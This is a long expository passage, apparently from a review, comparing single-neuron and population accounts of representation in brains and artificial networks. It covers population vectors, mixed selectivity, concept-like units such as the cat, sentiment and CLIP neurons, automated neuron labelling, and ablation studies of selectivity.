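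In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a result of brain damage in which a person may read PEACH aloud as "apricot". In another test, they added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained the network, it relearned quickly and also improved on words left out of the retraining. A network with one unit per word would not improve on the omitted words, because practising one word would not repair the connections for another. These simulations show what a distributed code can do, but the link to real brains rests on resemblances like the one with dyslexia.

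More surprisingly, the chapter argues that units can be more useful when each is less selective. Suppose that each unit responds to a dot anywhere inside its own circle on a page, and that the circles overlap. As the dot moves, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. Larger circles give more crossings along any line, so the pattern identifies the dot's position more precisely. For *k* quantities, such as position, orientation and size, precision is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), where *n* is the number of units and *r* the radius of the region each responds to. Doubling the radius doubles precision for two quantities and multiplies it by 32 for six. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. It fails when many dots appear close together, because each unit then responds to several of them.

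### The population vector

Neurons in the motor cortex, an area that helps control movement, respond in a similarly broad way. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded them while monkeys reached in different directions. A neuron typically fired most for reaches in one direction, its preferred direction, and gradually less for reaches further from that direction.

To work out the movement from the firing, Georgopoulos and colleagues assigned each neuron an arrow in its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the amount by which the neuron fires above its average rate. If the neuron fires below its average, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of all the arrows, called the population vector, points approximately in the direction of the movement.

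For example, four neurons might prefer right, up, left and down. Each fires at 20 + 10 × cos(*d*) impulses per second, where *d* is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction. If the monkey reaches to the right at about 37° above the horizontal, the cosines are 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.6.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Difference from average | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
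| Right | 28 | +8 | 8 to the right |
| Up | 26 | +6 | 6 up |
| Left | 12 | −8 | 8 to the right |
| Down | 14 | −6 | 6 up |

The votes add up to 16 to the right and 12 up, an arrow about 37° above the horizontal. No single neuron's firing could have identified this direction. The neuron that prefers right, for example, also fires at 28 when the monkey reaches 37° below the horizontal. The population vector consists of two directions in the activation space of these four neurons, with weights (1, 0, −1, 0) for left and right and (0, 1, 0, −1) for up and down.

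If we lose the neuron that prefers right, the remaining votes point to 56°, an error of 19°. With 100 such neurons, evenly spaced around the circle, losing any one would shift the answer by less than 0.6°.

The method also worked when the movement differed from what the monkey saw. Georgopoulos and colleagues trained monkeys to reach at an angle to a light instead of towards it. Before the arm moved, the population vector turned from the direction of the light to that of the coming reach, as if the monkey were rotating the movement in its mind.

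This is a strong case for reading a population together, but single-neuron descriptions are still useful. The calculation requires every neuron's preferred direction, which researchers find by recording neurons separately. A supporter of single neurons could accept the result and say that each neuron represents its preferred direction a little imprecisely.

### Mixed selectivity

This reply is harder to make about the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for following rules and planning, because many neurons there have no simple preference. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. The monkeys then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in the right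 order. Twelve sequences and two kinds of test gave 24 conditions.

Individual neurons responded to mixtures of aspects of the task. For example, a neuron might fire for one object only when it came first and only in one kind of test. Rigotti and colleagues could still decode each aspect from the population after removing individual neurons' average preferences for it. The neurons still responded differently to particular combinations, and a decoder that can identify the combination can also identify the kind of test.

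They argued that such neurons also let the cells that receive their signals perform more computations. The simplest example is a readout that should be on for "A or B but not both". Suppose one neuron's activity is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and another neuron responds to B in the same way. The readout multiplies each activity by a weight, adds the results and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold. It must stay off when neither A nor B is present, so the threshold cannot be below 0. It must turn on for A alone and for B alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, so any weights that meet these conditions turn the readout on when both are present.

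A third neuron that is active only when A and B are both present solves the problem. The readout can use weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5:

| Present | Neuron for A | Neuron for B | Neuron for A and B together | Weighted sum | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | on |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

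The mixture has to be nonlinear, meaning that the response to A and B together differs from the sum of the responses to each. A neuron whose activity is A + B would not help, because the readout can already form that sum. There are 16 ways to sort the four situations into "on" and "off". A readout of the first two neurons can produce 14 of them, and adding the third neuron makes all 16 possible.

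The neuron in this example is quite easy to describe, since it responds only to the combination of A and B. The logic therefore shows that some neurons must combine variables, but not that their responses must look disordered. Hinton and colleagues had made a similar point with a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. No weighted sum of single letters can pick out the words. Units for the pairs "wi" and "le" can help, but so can one unit for each whole word.

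Rigotti and colleagues applied the same kind of counting to the monkeys' neurons, estimating how many ways a linear readout could sort the conditions into two groups. They used this count to measure how many dimensions the activity occupied. The number of dimensions was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made errors, which suggests that they needed the mixed responses to do the task.

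The fall has other possible explanations. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, point out that a readout can also fail because the neurons are noisier. Some errors happen when an animal is exploring other options, which makes neural activity noisier. Other studies have found that the number of dimensions rises during exploration.

Researchers also disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. A review, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, describes populations in which the mixture varies from cell to cell and neurons do not fall into distinct categories. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas. In monkeys comparing numbers, *Sequential neuronal processing of number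 values, abstract decision, and action* found some prefrontal neurons that responded only to number or only to the decision, and others with mixed responses. In human recordings, Bausch and colleagues rarely found neurons that responded to particular combinations. Mixed selectivity therefore seems to be one way neurons respond, and how much of it researchers find depends on the brain area, the task and the test they use.

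### Neurons that seem to respond to nothing

Some neurons show no preference in an experiment, and researchers often leave them out of the analysis. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note that clearly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon, so studying only those may ignore much of the brain.

A readout can use an untuned neuron to cancel noise that it shares with a tuned one, as in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's example. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times on average when an object is on the left and 12 times when it is on the right. Its count also varies from trial to trial because of normally distributed noise, made up of a fluctuation it shares with a neighbour (standard deviation 4) and noise of its own (standard deviation 1). From this count alone, an observer can guess the side correctly about 60% of the time. The neighbour fires 10 times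 on average wherever the object is, with the same shared fluctuation and its own noise of standard deviation 1. Subtracting the neighbour's count from the first neuron's removes the shared fluctuation, and the observer then guesses correctly about 76% of the time.

In 2017, Matthew Leavitt and colleagues recorded groups of prefrontal neurons in monkeys that were remembering a location. The small groups from which they could best decode the location often included neurons that were poorly selective for it. Joel Zylberberg has shown mathematically how untuned neurons can add to the information in a population.

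In 2019 Michele Insanally and colleagues recorded from the auditory and frontal cortex of rats that had learned to respond to a particular tone. Some neurons did not noticeably change their average firing rate during the task, but the timing of their impulses contained information about the tone and the rat's choice. This is weaker evidence for populations, because a single neuron's timing can carry such information too. It mainly shows that "untuned" neurons are often untuned only by the measure the researchers chose. In the frontal cortex, however, a given timing had the same meaning across neurons on correct trials but not on errors, which does link the result to the group.

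### The population doctrine

By the late 2010s, researchers could record hundreds of neurons at once. In *Towards the neural population doctrine*, Saxena and Cunningham (2019) argue that neuroscience is coming to see populations of neurons as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. They draw evidence from four areas: variability shared across neurons, decoding, changes in activity over time, and artificial neural networks.

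Ebitz and Hayden organise the doctrine around five ideas. The *state space* is the activation space of a group of recorded neurons, and the *manifold* is the part of it that their activity occupies. The manifold usually has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, because the neurons' activities are correlated. A *coding dimension* is a direction along which activity varies with something in the task, such as the colour of an object. Several coding dimensions can form a *subspace*. *Dynamics* are the forces that push activity from one point to the next, and they depend on the network's connections and inputs.

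These ideas have led researchers to analyses they might not otherwise have tried. In activation space, the points (3, 4) and (6, 8) lie in the same direction from the origin, but the second is twice as far away. Andrew Jaegle and colleagues found that the direction of activity in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex indicated which object an animal was seeing, while the distance from the origin predicted how well it would remember the object later. That distance depends on all the neurons, including those that respond most strongly to other objects. Ebitz and Hayden doubt that a researcher studying neurons one by one would have combined them this way.

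In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer distinguish two ways of explaining cognition. In what they call the Sherringtonian view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, specific neurons perform operations on signals and pass the results to other neurons through specific connections, so an explanation resembles a wiring diagram. In the Hopfieldian view, after the physicist John Hopfield, cognition consists of movement within a space of representations, or changes from one such space to another. Populations of neurons implement these spaces, and which neurons they are and how they connect is secondary. Barack and Krakauer argue that only the Hopfieldian view can provide the main explanations of cognition.

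Ebitz and Hayden are sympathetic to the population doctrine but don't think it requires giving up explanations at other levels. This seems the better position, because a wiring diagram explains a simple reflex well, and nobody has shown that every cognitive ability is too complicated for such an explanation.

### Does the brain use what researchers can decode?

Much of the evidence for populations comes from decoding, which shows only that information is present. Ebitz and Hayden give the example of an option's value, which researchers can decode from many brain regions. These regions may represent value so that others can act on it, but the activity could equally be a by-product of the calculations that lead to a choice, since those are related to value too. Similarly, decoding the speed of a movement doesn't show how the brain produces a fast one.

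Untuned neurons raise the same problem. A researcher can choose weights that subtract one neuron's noise from another's, but this does not show that any cell in the brain performs this subtraction. With mixed selectivity, some other area would have to separate the mixed signals before using them. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, a review of short-term memory, notes that researchers may not have discovered how this happens.

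A 2014 experiment by Patrick Sadtler and colleagues gives better evidence that the structure of a population's activity matters to the brain itself. They used a computer to translate the activity of monkeys' neurons into cursor movements, then changed the translation. According to Barrett and colleagues, the monkeys could adapt when the new translation required patterns within the existing manifold, but not when it required patterns outside it. Ebitz and Hayden say more cautiously that patterns on the manifold are easier to learn. On either account, the manifold predicts what an animal can readily learn, so it is more than a convenient summary of the data. The experiment does not show which directions within the manifold other parts of the brain use.

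A related objection is that a path through activation space describes what a population does without explaining why. Researchers try to explain this with theories of dynamics. In one common model of decision-making, activity starts in an undecided state and moves towards one of several stable states, called attractors, each corresponding to a choice. The model predicts that disturbing the neurons should affect the choice more before activity has settled than after. Charles Kopec and colleagues used light to disturb decision-making regions in rats and found this pattern.

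But the model needs only two or three groups of neurons that excite themselves and inhibit one another, so the mechanism it proposes is a small circuit. Liset de la Prida's work on the hippocampus also suggests that the type of neuron matters. She found that specific types control the properties of neural manifolds, as The Transmitter reports in *Population coding*.

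## The case for single neurons in artificial networks

Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron while they show a network a million images, and they can set any neuron to any value and see what changes. In the 2010s several teams found neurons that responded to things like faces, lamps or whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had designed the networks to have such neurons.

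### The cat neuron

Image networks usually learn from pictures that people have labelled. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could develop a neuron for faces without any labels. The idea of grandmother neurons inspired the project. Success would suggest that a baby could, in principle, learn to group faces just by seeing a lot of them.

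The researchers took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections on them, using 1,000 computers for three days. The network had to reproduce each frame from the activity of its neurons, with a penalty for activating many of them.

They then tested every neuron as a detector. For faces, they used 13,026 pictures of faces and about 24,000 of other things, tried 20 thresholds for each neuron, and kept the one that best separated the faces from the rest. They did the same for human bodies and cat faces.

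| Test | Always answering "no" | Best neuron before training | Best neuron after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 74.8% |

The cat detector became known as the "cat neuron". Le and colleagues chose the best neuron and threshold using the test pictures, which inflates the scores. But the same procedure gained very little in the untrained network, so most of the improvement came from learning. When they removed pictures with faces from the training data, the best face neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. The cat neuron still misclassified about a quarter of the pictures, so it was far from a grandmother cell.

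### Object detectors in scene classifiers

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a network trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Its training labels named only the scenes, but the network relied on the objects in them. The researchers removed pieces of a photograph one at a time, always choosing the piece that mattered least, until the network no longer recognised the scene. In 87% of bedroom photographs, the bed was among the last things left.

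To find out what individual units responded to, online workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most. They named what the regions had in common and marked any that did not fit. A unit's precision was the share of regions that fit, and about 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%.

In a late layer of the network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how well that object distinguishes one scene from another (0.84) than with how often it appeared in the pictures (0.54). This suggests that the network learned these units because they helped with its task. The other 115 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also used textures or parts of objects.

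### Network Dissection

Asking people to label units is slow, and people can choose a label to fit whatever they see. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a fixed procedure. They assembled a large set of images in which people had already labelled the individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for each unit is:

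1. Run the network on all the images and record the unit's feature map for each.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap by the total area that either of them covers.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

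This cutoff is lenient. Suppose the images contain a million pixels, and a unit's marked regions and the lamps each cover 5,000 of them. An overlap of 385 pixels is enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector, because 385 ÷ (5,000 + 5,000 − 385) is just over 0.04. More than 92% of the marked area would contain no lamp. But two unrelated sets of regions would overlap by only about 25 pixels, so the unit must have something to do with lamps.

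Bau and colleagues also had people check the automatic labels. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, they used the 194 units for which people had agreed on a description. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units and a human-written label for 91%. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the image set had too few labels for simple patterns. The method can only find concepts that someone has labelled. It found far fewer concepts when the researchers rotated the axes of activation space so that each unit was a mixture of neurons.

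### What the labelled units do

A label describes what a unit responds to, but the network might not use that response. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) therefore combined labelling with ablation. It studied VGG-16, an image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the last convolutional layer responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "runway". On a separate set of object photographs, a threshold on this unit's activation distinguished aeroplanes from other things with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

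They then set each unit in this layer to zero in turn and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four units that mattered most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the effect of removing more of the layer's 512 units.

| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming the scene out of 365 (chance 0.27%) |
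|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. The researchers ranked the units on the training images and tested them on new ones, so the effect was not just due to choosing units that happened to matter in the test.

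This is strong evidence that the network depends on small groups of units for particular abilities. It is weaker evidence that the units' concept labels are accurate, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage their removal caused rather than by what they responded to. However, units that were important for many scenes also tended to match a concept more closely, as we would expect if the network recognises scenes by the objects in them.

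The same study examined a network that generates pictures of outdoor church scenes. Turning off 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the area covered by trees, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings behind them. Activating 20 "door" units added doors to buildings in sensible places, such as where there had been a window, but not in the sky. The units therefore affected the picture as their labels suggested, but the rest of the network determined whether a door appeared and what it looked like.

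### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found an even clearer example in text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a linear classifier to the units' activity to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and found that one unit tracked sentiment by itself.

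On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this single unit classified sentiment correctly 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Almost all the information about sentiment that a linear classifier could use was therefore available in one neuron.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network was generating text. The network produced positive reviews when the value was 1 and negative reviews when it was −1, though some of the negative reviews still contained a positive sentence. This may be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

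The researchers did not know why the network represented sentiment in one unit. Representing a review's sentiment helps the network predict the next words, but a direction spread over many units would work equally well. The researchers suggested that the network's design might matter. Its "gates" control each unit separately, setting how much of its activity to keep, and this may favour storing information in individual units.

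### Multimodal neurons

The artificial neurons most like concept cells came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls these neurons multimodal because they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. A neuron for *Friends* responded to Jennifer Aniston, though CLIP had no neuron specifically for her.

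To see how common such neurons were, Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They could interpret 38. Another nine were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the other three.

Goh and colleagues examined a neuron for Donald Trump more closely by sorting about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. When its activity was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower levels it also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. Its activity fell below zero for other people, such as Martin Luther King Jr. The label "Trump" fits the strongest responses well but leaves out the weaker ones, which the rest of the network also receives. The researchers prefer to think of such neurons as representing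 topics and worry that the term "concept neuron" encourages people to read too much into them.

CLIP had no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognised. It represented them with combinations of neurons, and the combination for Pence included the Trump neuron. The representation of a place could be even harder to find. OpenAI's research summary *multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron. They also could not explain the ability by combining neurons for things like "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated structure.

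### Why start with neurons?

The best argument for neurons is that they are actual parts of the network, so we don't have to search for them as we do for directions. If we train a second model to find directions, we may explain that model's mistakes instead. Bau and colleagues make this point about their own method, which interprets the network's calculations directly. Neurons are also easy to intervene on. We can switch one off, as in the ski-resort experiment, or set its value, as with the sentiment neuron.

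This is a good reason to look at neurons first, but we may not find the one we are looking for, as the missing San Francisco neuron shows. The neurons also need labels. In the 2020 study, the labels came from a second network that had learned to find objects in pictures, so only the units themselves could be defined without an extra model.

Driving a neuron shows that it can affect the output, but the network may not need it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite an experiment in which removing the sentiment neuron made little difference. They think people find single neurons appealing largely because spaces with thousands of dimensions are hard to imagine. A striking picture of what activates one neuron can lead a researcher to assume that the neuron does one clear job, or that the rest of the network works the same way.

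### Do "object detectors" detect objects?

Another objection is that the labels are often wrong. Jeffrey Bowers, who defended grandmother cells in the brain, helped make this case about artificial networks. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Ella Gale, Bowers and colleagues tested about 5,200 hidden units of AlexNet on some 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

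Common measures of selectivity gave very different results for the same units. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 on the class-mean index. But only 14 of them had more than 90% of their 60 most activating images in one class. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

Gale and colleagues' main example is a unit that seems to detect Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, so it easily meets the 75% criterion that Zhou and colleagues used. But the full set of images included 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that selects only those 60 images catches only 5% of them. Another 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also tried the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, and report that over 99% of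 the images above it did not show Monarchs.

This last figure makes the unit sound worse than it is. Only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch, so a unit that fired for every Monarch and for 10% of the other images would still be wrong 98% of the time it fired. At the best threshold, the share of Monarch images that activated the unit was 82 percentage points higher than the share of other images that did. This is equivalent to 91% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images. The aeroplane unit scored 85.6% on the same measure, although its test was probably harder because it included images that the network had misclassified.

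So a unit that one team refuses to call a detector may be at least as good as one that another team does call a detector. Gale and colleagues accept that where to draw the line is a matter of terminology. More importantly, they argue that the unit probably responds to visual features that are common in Monarchs but also occur elsewhere. If so, "Monarch detector" poorly explains what the unit contributes when the network processes images of anything else.

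They found similar problems with units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors in two other networks. They tested the units on 100,000 photographs, 300 of which were labelled as buses. Of the 100 photographs that most activated the best of these units, 58 had the bus label. Another unit had the highest overlap score for buses in its network, but none of its top 100 photographs had that label. Some of these errors may come from the labelling, because each photograph had only one label, so a street scene with a bus in it could count as a false alarm.

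Another popular way to interpret a unit is to generate an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues asked volunteers whether sets of these images showed a recognisable object. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, but for fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested.

No hidden unit responded more strongly to every member of a class than to everything else. The closest was another Monarch unit, but an image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did. AlexNet only has to identify one image at a time, unlike the short-term memory networks in which Bowers and colleagues had found perfectly selective units, so the result fits Bowers's explanation of why selective units develop. But the memory networks were also far smaller, which could account for the difference.

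### Automated descriptions

Language models have too many neurons for people to label by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues used one language model to write a description of every neuron in another, GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having a model use it to predict how active the neuron would be on various texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description is no help.

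A single description will score poorly if a neuron has several meanings. Suppose a neuron is active for 20 out of 100 short texts, ten with dates and ten with recipes. The description "dates" correctly predicts half of the active texts, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.67 with the neuron's activity. A vaguer description that covers all 20 active texts and 20 inactive ones has a correlation of 0.61. The score also depends on how well the second model can predict activity from a description, so a low score does not always mean the description is bad.

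Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, 2025) give each neuron five descriptions. They collect 1,000 text excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, sort them into five groups by meaning, and ask a language model to describe each group. If the five descriptions are very similar, the neuron probably has only one meaning. To test a description, they have a language model write ten new texts that fit it. They then compare the neuron's responses to these texts with its responses to 1,000 random ones. The score is the chance that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

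For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions from 2023. But choosing the best of five would raise the score even if the descriptions were no better, and the average over all five was only 0.65. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the best description scored 0.71 and the average was 0.52. Many neurons therefore have at least one description that predicts their activity fairly well, but the method also produces many poor ones.

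Kopf and colleagues also used their method on features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features. The best descriptions scored only 0.57 and 0.54 in the two models they tried. They had described neurons in other models, so the scores do not show that neurons are easier to describe than features.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions per neuron vary. Its system breaks a first description into separate conditions, groups those with similar meanings, and repeatedly rewrites each group's description to improve its predictions. Depending on the layer, it found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These numbers partly depend on how similar two conditions must be for the system to count them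 as one meaning.

The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activity by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. Even at 0.66, the predictions account for only about 44% of the variation in a neuron's activity, so several descriptions together may still miss much of what the neuron responds to.

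## Does a network lose more when a selective neuron is removed?

Bau and colleagues chose their ski-resort units by how much damage removing them caused, so their experiment did not test whether a network depends most on the units with the clearest responses. Morcos and colleagues tested this in 2018 and found almost no connection between how clearly a unit responded and how much the network depended on it. Other researchers soon repeated the experiment in different ways, and their results appear to conflict because they measured different things.

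### Networks that memorise break sooner

Morcos and colleagues studied three image classifiers. The smallest had two hidden layers and identified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An 11-layer convolutional network sorted small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The largest had 50 layers and sorted photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes.

They first set more and more units to zero, in ten random orders, and recorded the accuracy as they went. A network that relies heavily on individual units should lose accuracy early.

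They used this test to compare networks that had learned in different ways. For some networks they shuffled part or all of the labels in the training data, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "lorry". A network can learn such labels only by memorising individual pictures. All the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training pictures, but those trained on shuffled labels lost that accuracy after fewer units were removed. Adding random noise to every unit also harmed these networks more. Noise disturbs activity in every direction in activation space, so the memorising networks were fragile in general, not only to the removal of whole units.

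Morcos and colleagues explain this by arguing that memorising thousands of unrelated facts uses more of a network's capacity than learning a few general patterns, so removing a randomly chosen unit is more likely to hurt performance.

The same was true of networks trained on correct labels. The researchers trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10, all with the same design and data, but with different starting weights, learning rates and orders of training pictures. The five that did best on new pictures withstood removal better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks, the rank correlation between robustness to removal and accuracy on new pictures was 0.914. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.)

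Dropout, a common training method, switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels could lose about that share of their units without losing accuracy, but their accuracy dropped quickly when more were removed. We would expect this if training had produced just enough copies of each piece of information to survive dropout.

Batch normalization rescales each unit's activity during training so that its average and spread stay similar across batches of examples. Networks trained with it withstood the removal of units much better. Their units were also less selective, although each carried more information about the class on average. Morcos and colleagues therefore suspected that selective units might be unhelpful. But batch normalization changes many things about training, so the comparison can't show that lower selectivity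 made the networks robust. Researchers have since tested the role of selectivity directly by penalizing it during training.

### Selective units were no more important

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with how much its removal increased the network's loss on test images. The loss is higher when the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

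In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit usually did less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than others. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

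Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, report that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing neurons with no obvious preference. The research paper suggests that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them may give a misleading picture of how it works.

The experiment measured selectivity only for the classes that the networks had to name. A unit that responds only to vertical edges, for example, would get a low score because such edges occur in every class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that units selective for such features might behave differently, and Ukita found some evidence that they do. In that experiment, removing early-layer units selective for line orientation did more harm than removing unselective ones.

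### Overall accuracy hides losses in single classes

Averaging the damage over all classes makes selective units look less important. Suppose a ReLU unit is active for only one of 1,000 equally common classes. Its activity is already zero for images of the other 999 classes, so setting it to zero changes nothing for those images. Even if the network then misclassifies every image of the preferred class, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Removing a unit that is active for half of the classes could lower accuracy by up to 50 points.

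In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the damage to each class separately. They removed single units from AlexNet and from a newer 18-layer network, each trained on either scenes or objects. One unit in the AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Removing it reduced accuracy over all 365 scene classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. These two classes account for about half of the total loss, since an average of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points.

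Other units gave similar results. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the same layer as the bed unit each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed. Removing the ten units that mattered most for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units had a negligible effect.

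These figures call for some caution, because the worst loss among 365 classes will be fairly large even when the changes are random. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by rotating the axes of activation space at random and removing one of the new directions at a time. The worst class lost less than when they removed actual units, so the concentrated damage was not just a result of picking the worst class.

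Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the original finding that selective units matter less for overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to reduce accuracy on the class it affected most. They call this correlation particularly strong, while Barrett and colleagues call it relatively weak, at about −0.22. The sign is negative because Barrett and colleagues count a loss of accuracy as a negative number. A correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variation between units. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, while many others were unimportant.

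A unit's selectivity may be a better guide to which class its removal will harm most than to how large the harm will be. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the most harmed class from a unit's selectivity for every class. They trained it on units from three networks and tested it on units from two others, where it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

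The contrast between overall and per-class damage also appears in language networks. Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, trained a network with 50 neurons to mark names of people, places and organisations in text. For each label, they ranked neurons by how much more each contributed to the label's score on words that received that label than on other words. Removing neurons in this order quickly reduced accuracy for that label but hardly affected overall accuracy. Some neurons ranked highly for two labels, and removing one of these harmed both.

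Averaging over classes can't fully explain the original result. With only ten classes, removing a perfectly selective unit could still lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, a sizable drop. Mutual information also failed to predict the damage from removing a unit, even though it gives high scores to units that are informative about many classes.

Some of the unimportant selective units may be left over from an earlier stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) followed 50-layer networks as they learned to classify ImageNet. Class-selective units appeared within the first few passes through the training data, then became much less common but did not disappear. Removing single neurons showed that these units were important during the early phase. Morcos and colleagues had tested finished networks, where the units might no longer serve the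 function that led them to form.

### Comparing units from different layers

Pooling units from different layers creates another problem. In all three of Morcos and colleagues' networks, removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones. Selectivity also increased with depth in the two larger networks, so their least selective units tend to be in the layers where removing any unit does more damage.

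Pooling units from different layers can reverse the correlation between selectivity and importance, an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose a first layer has two units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, respectively. A second layer has units with selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more. But across both layers, removing one of the two most selective units lowers accuracy by an average of 2 points, compared with 5 for the other two, so selectivity seems to make a unit less important.

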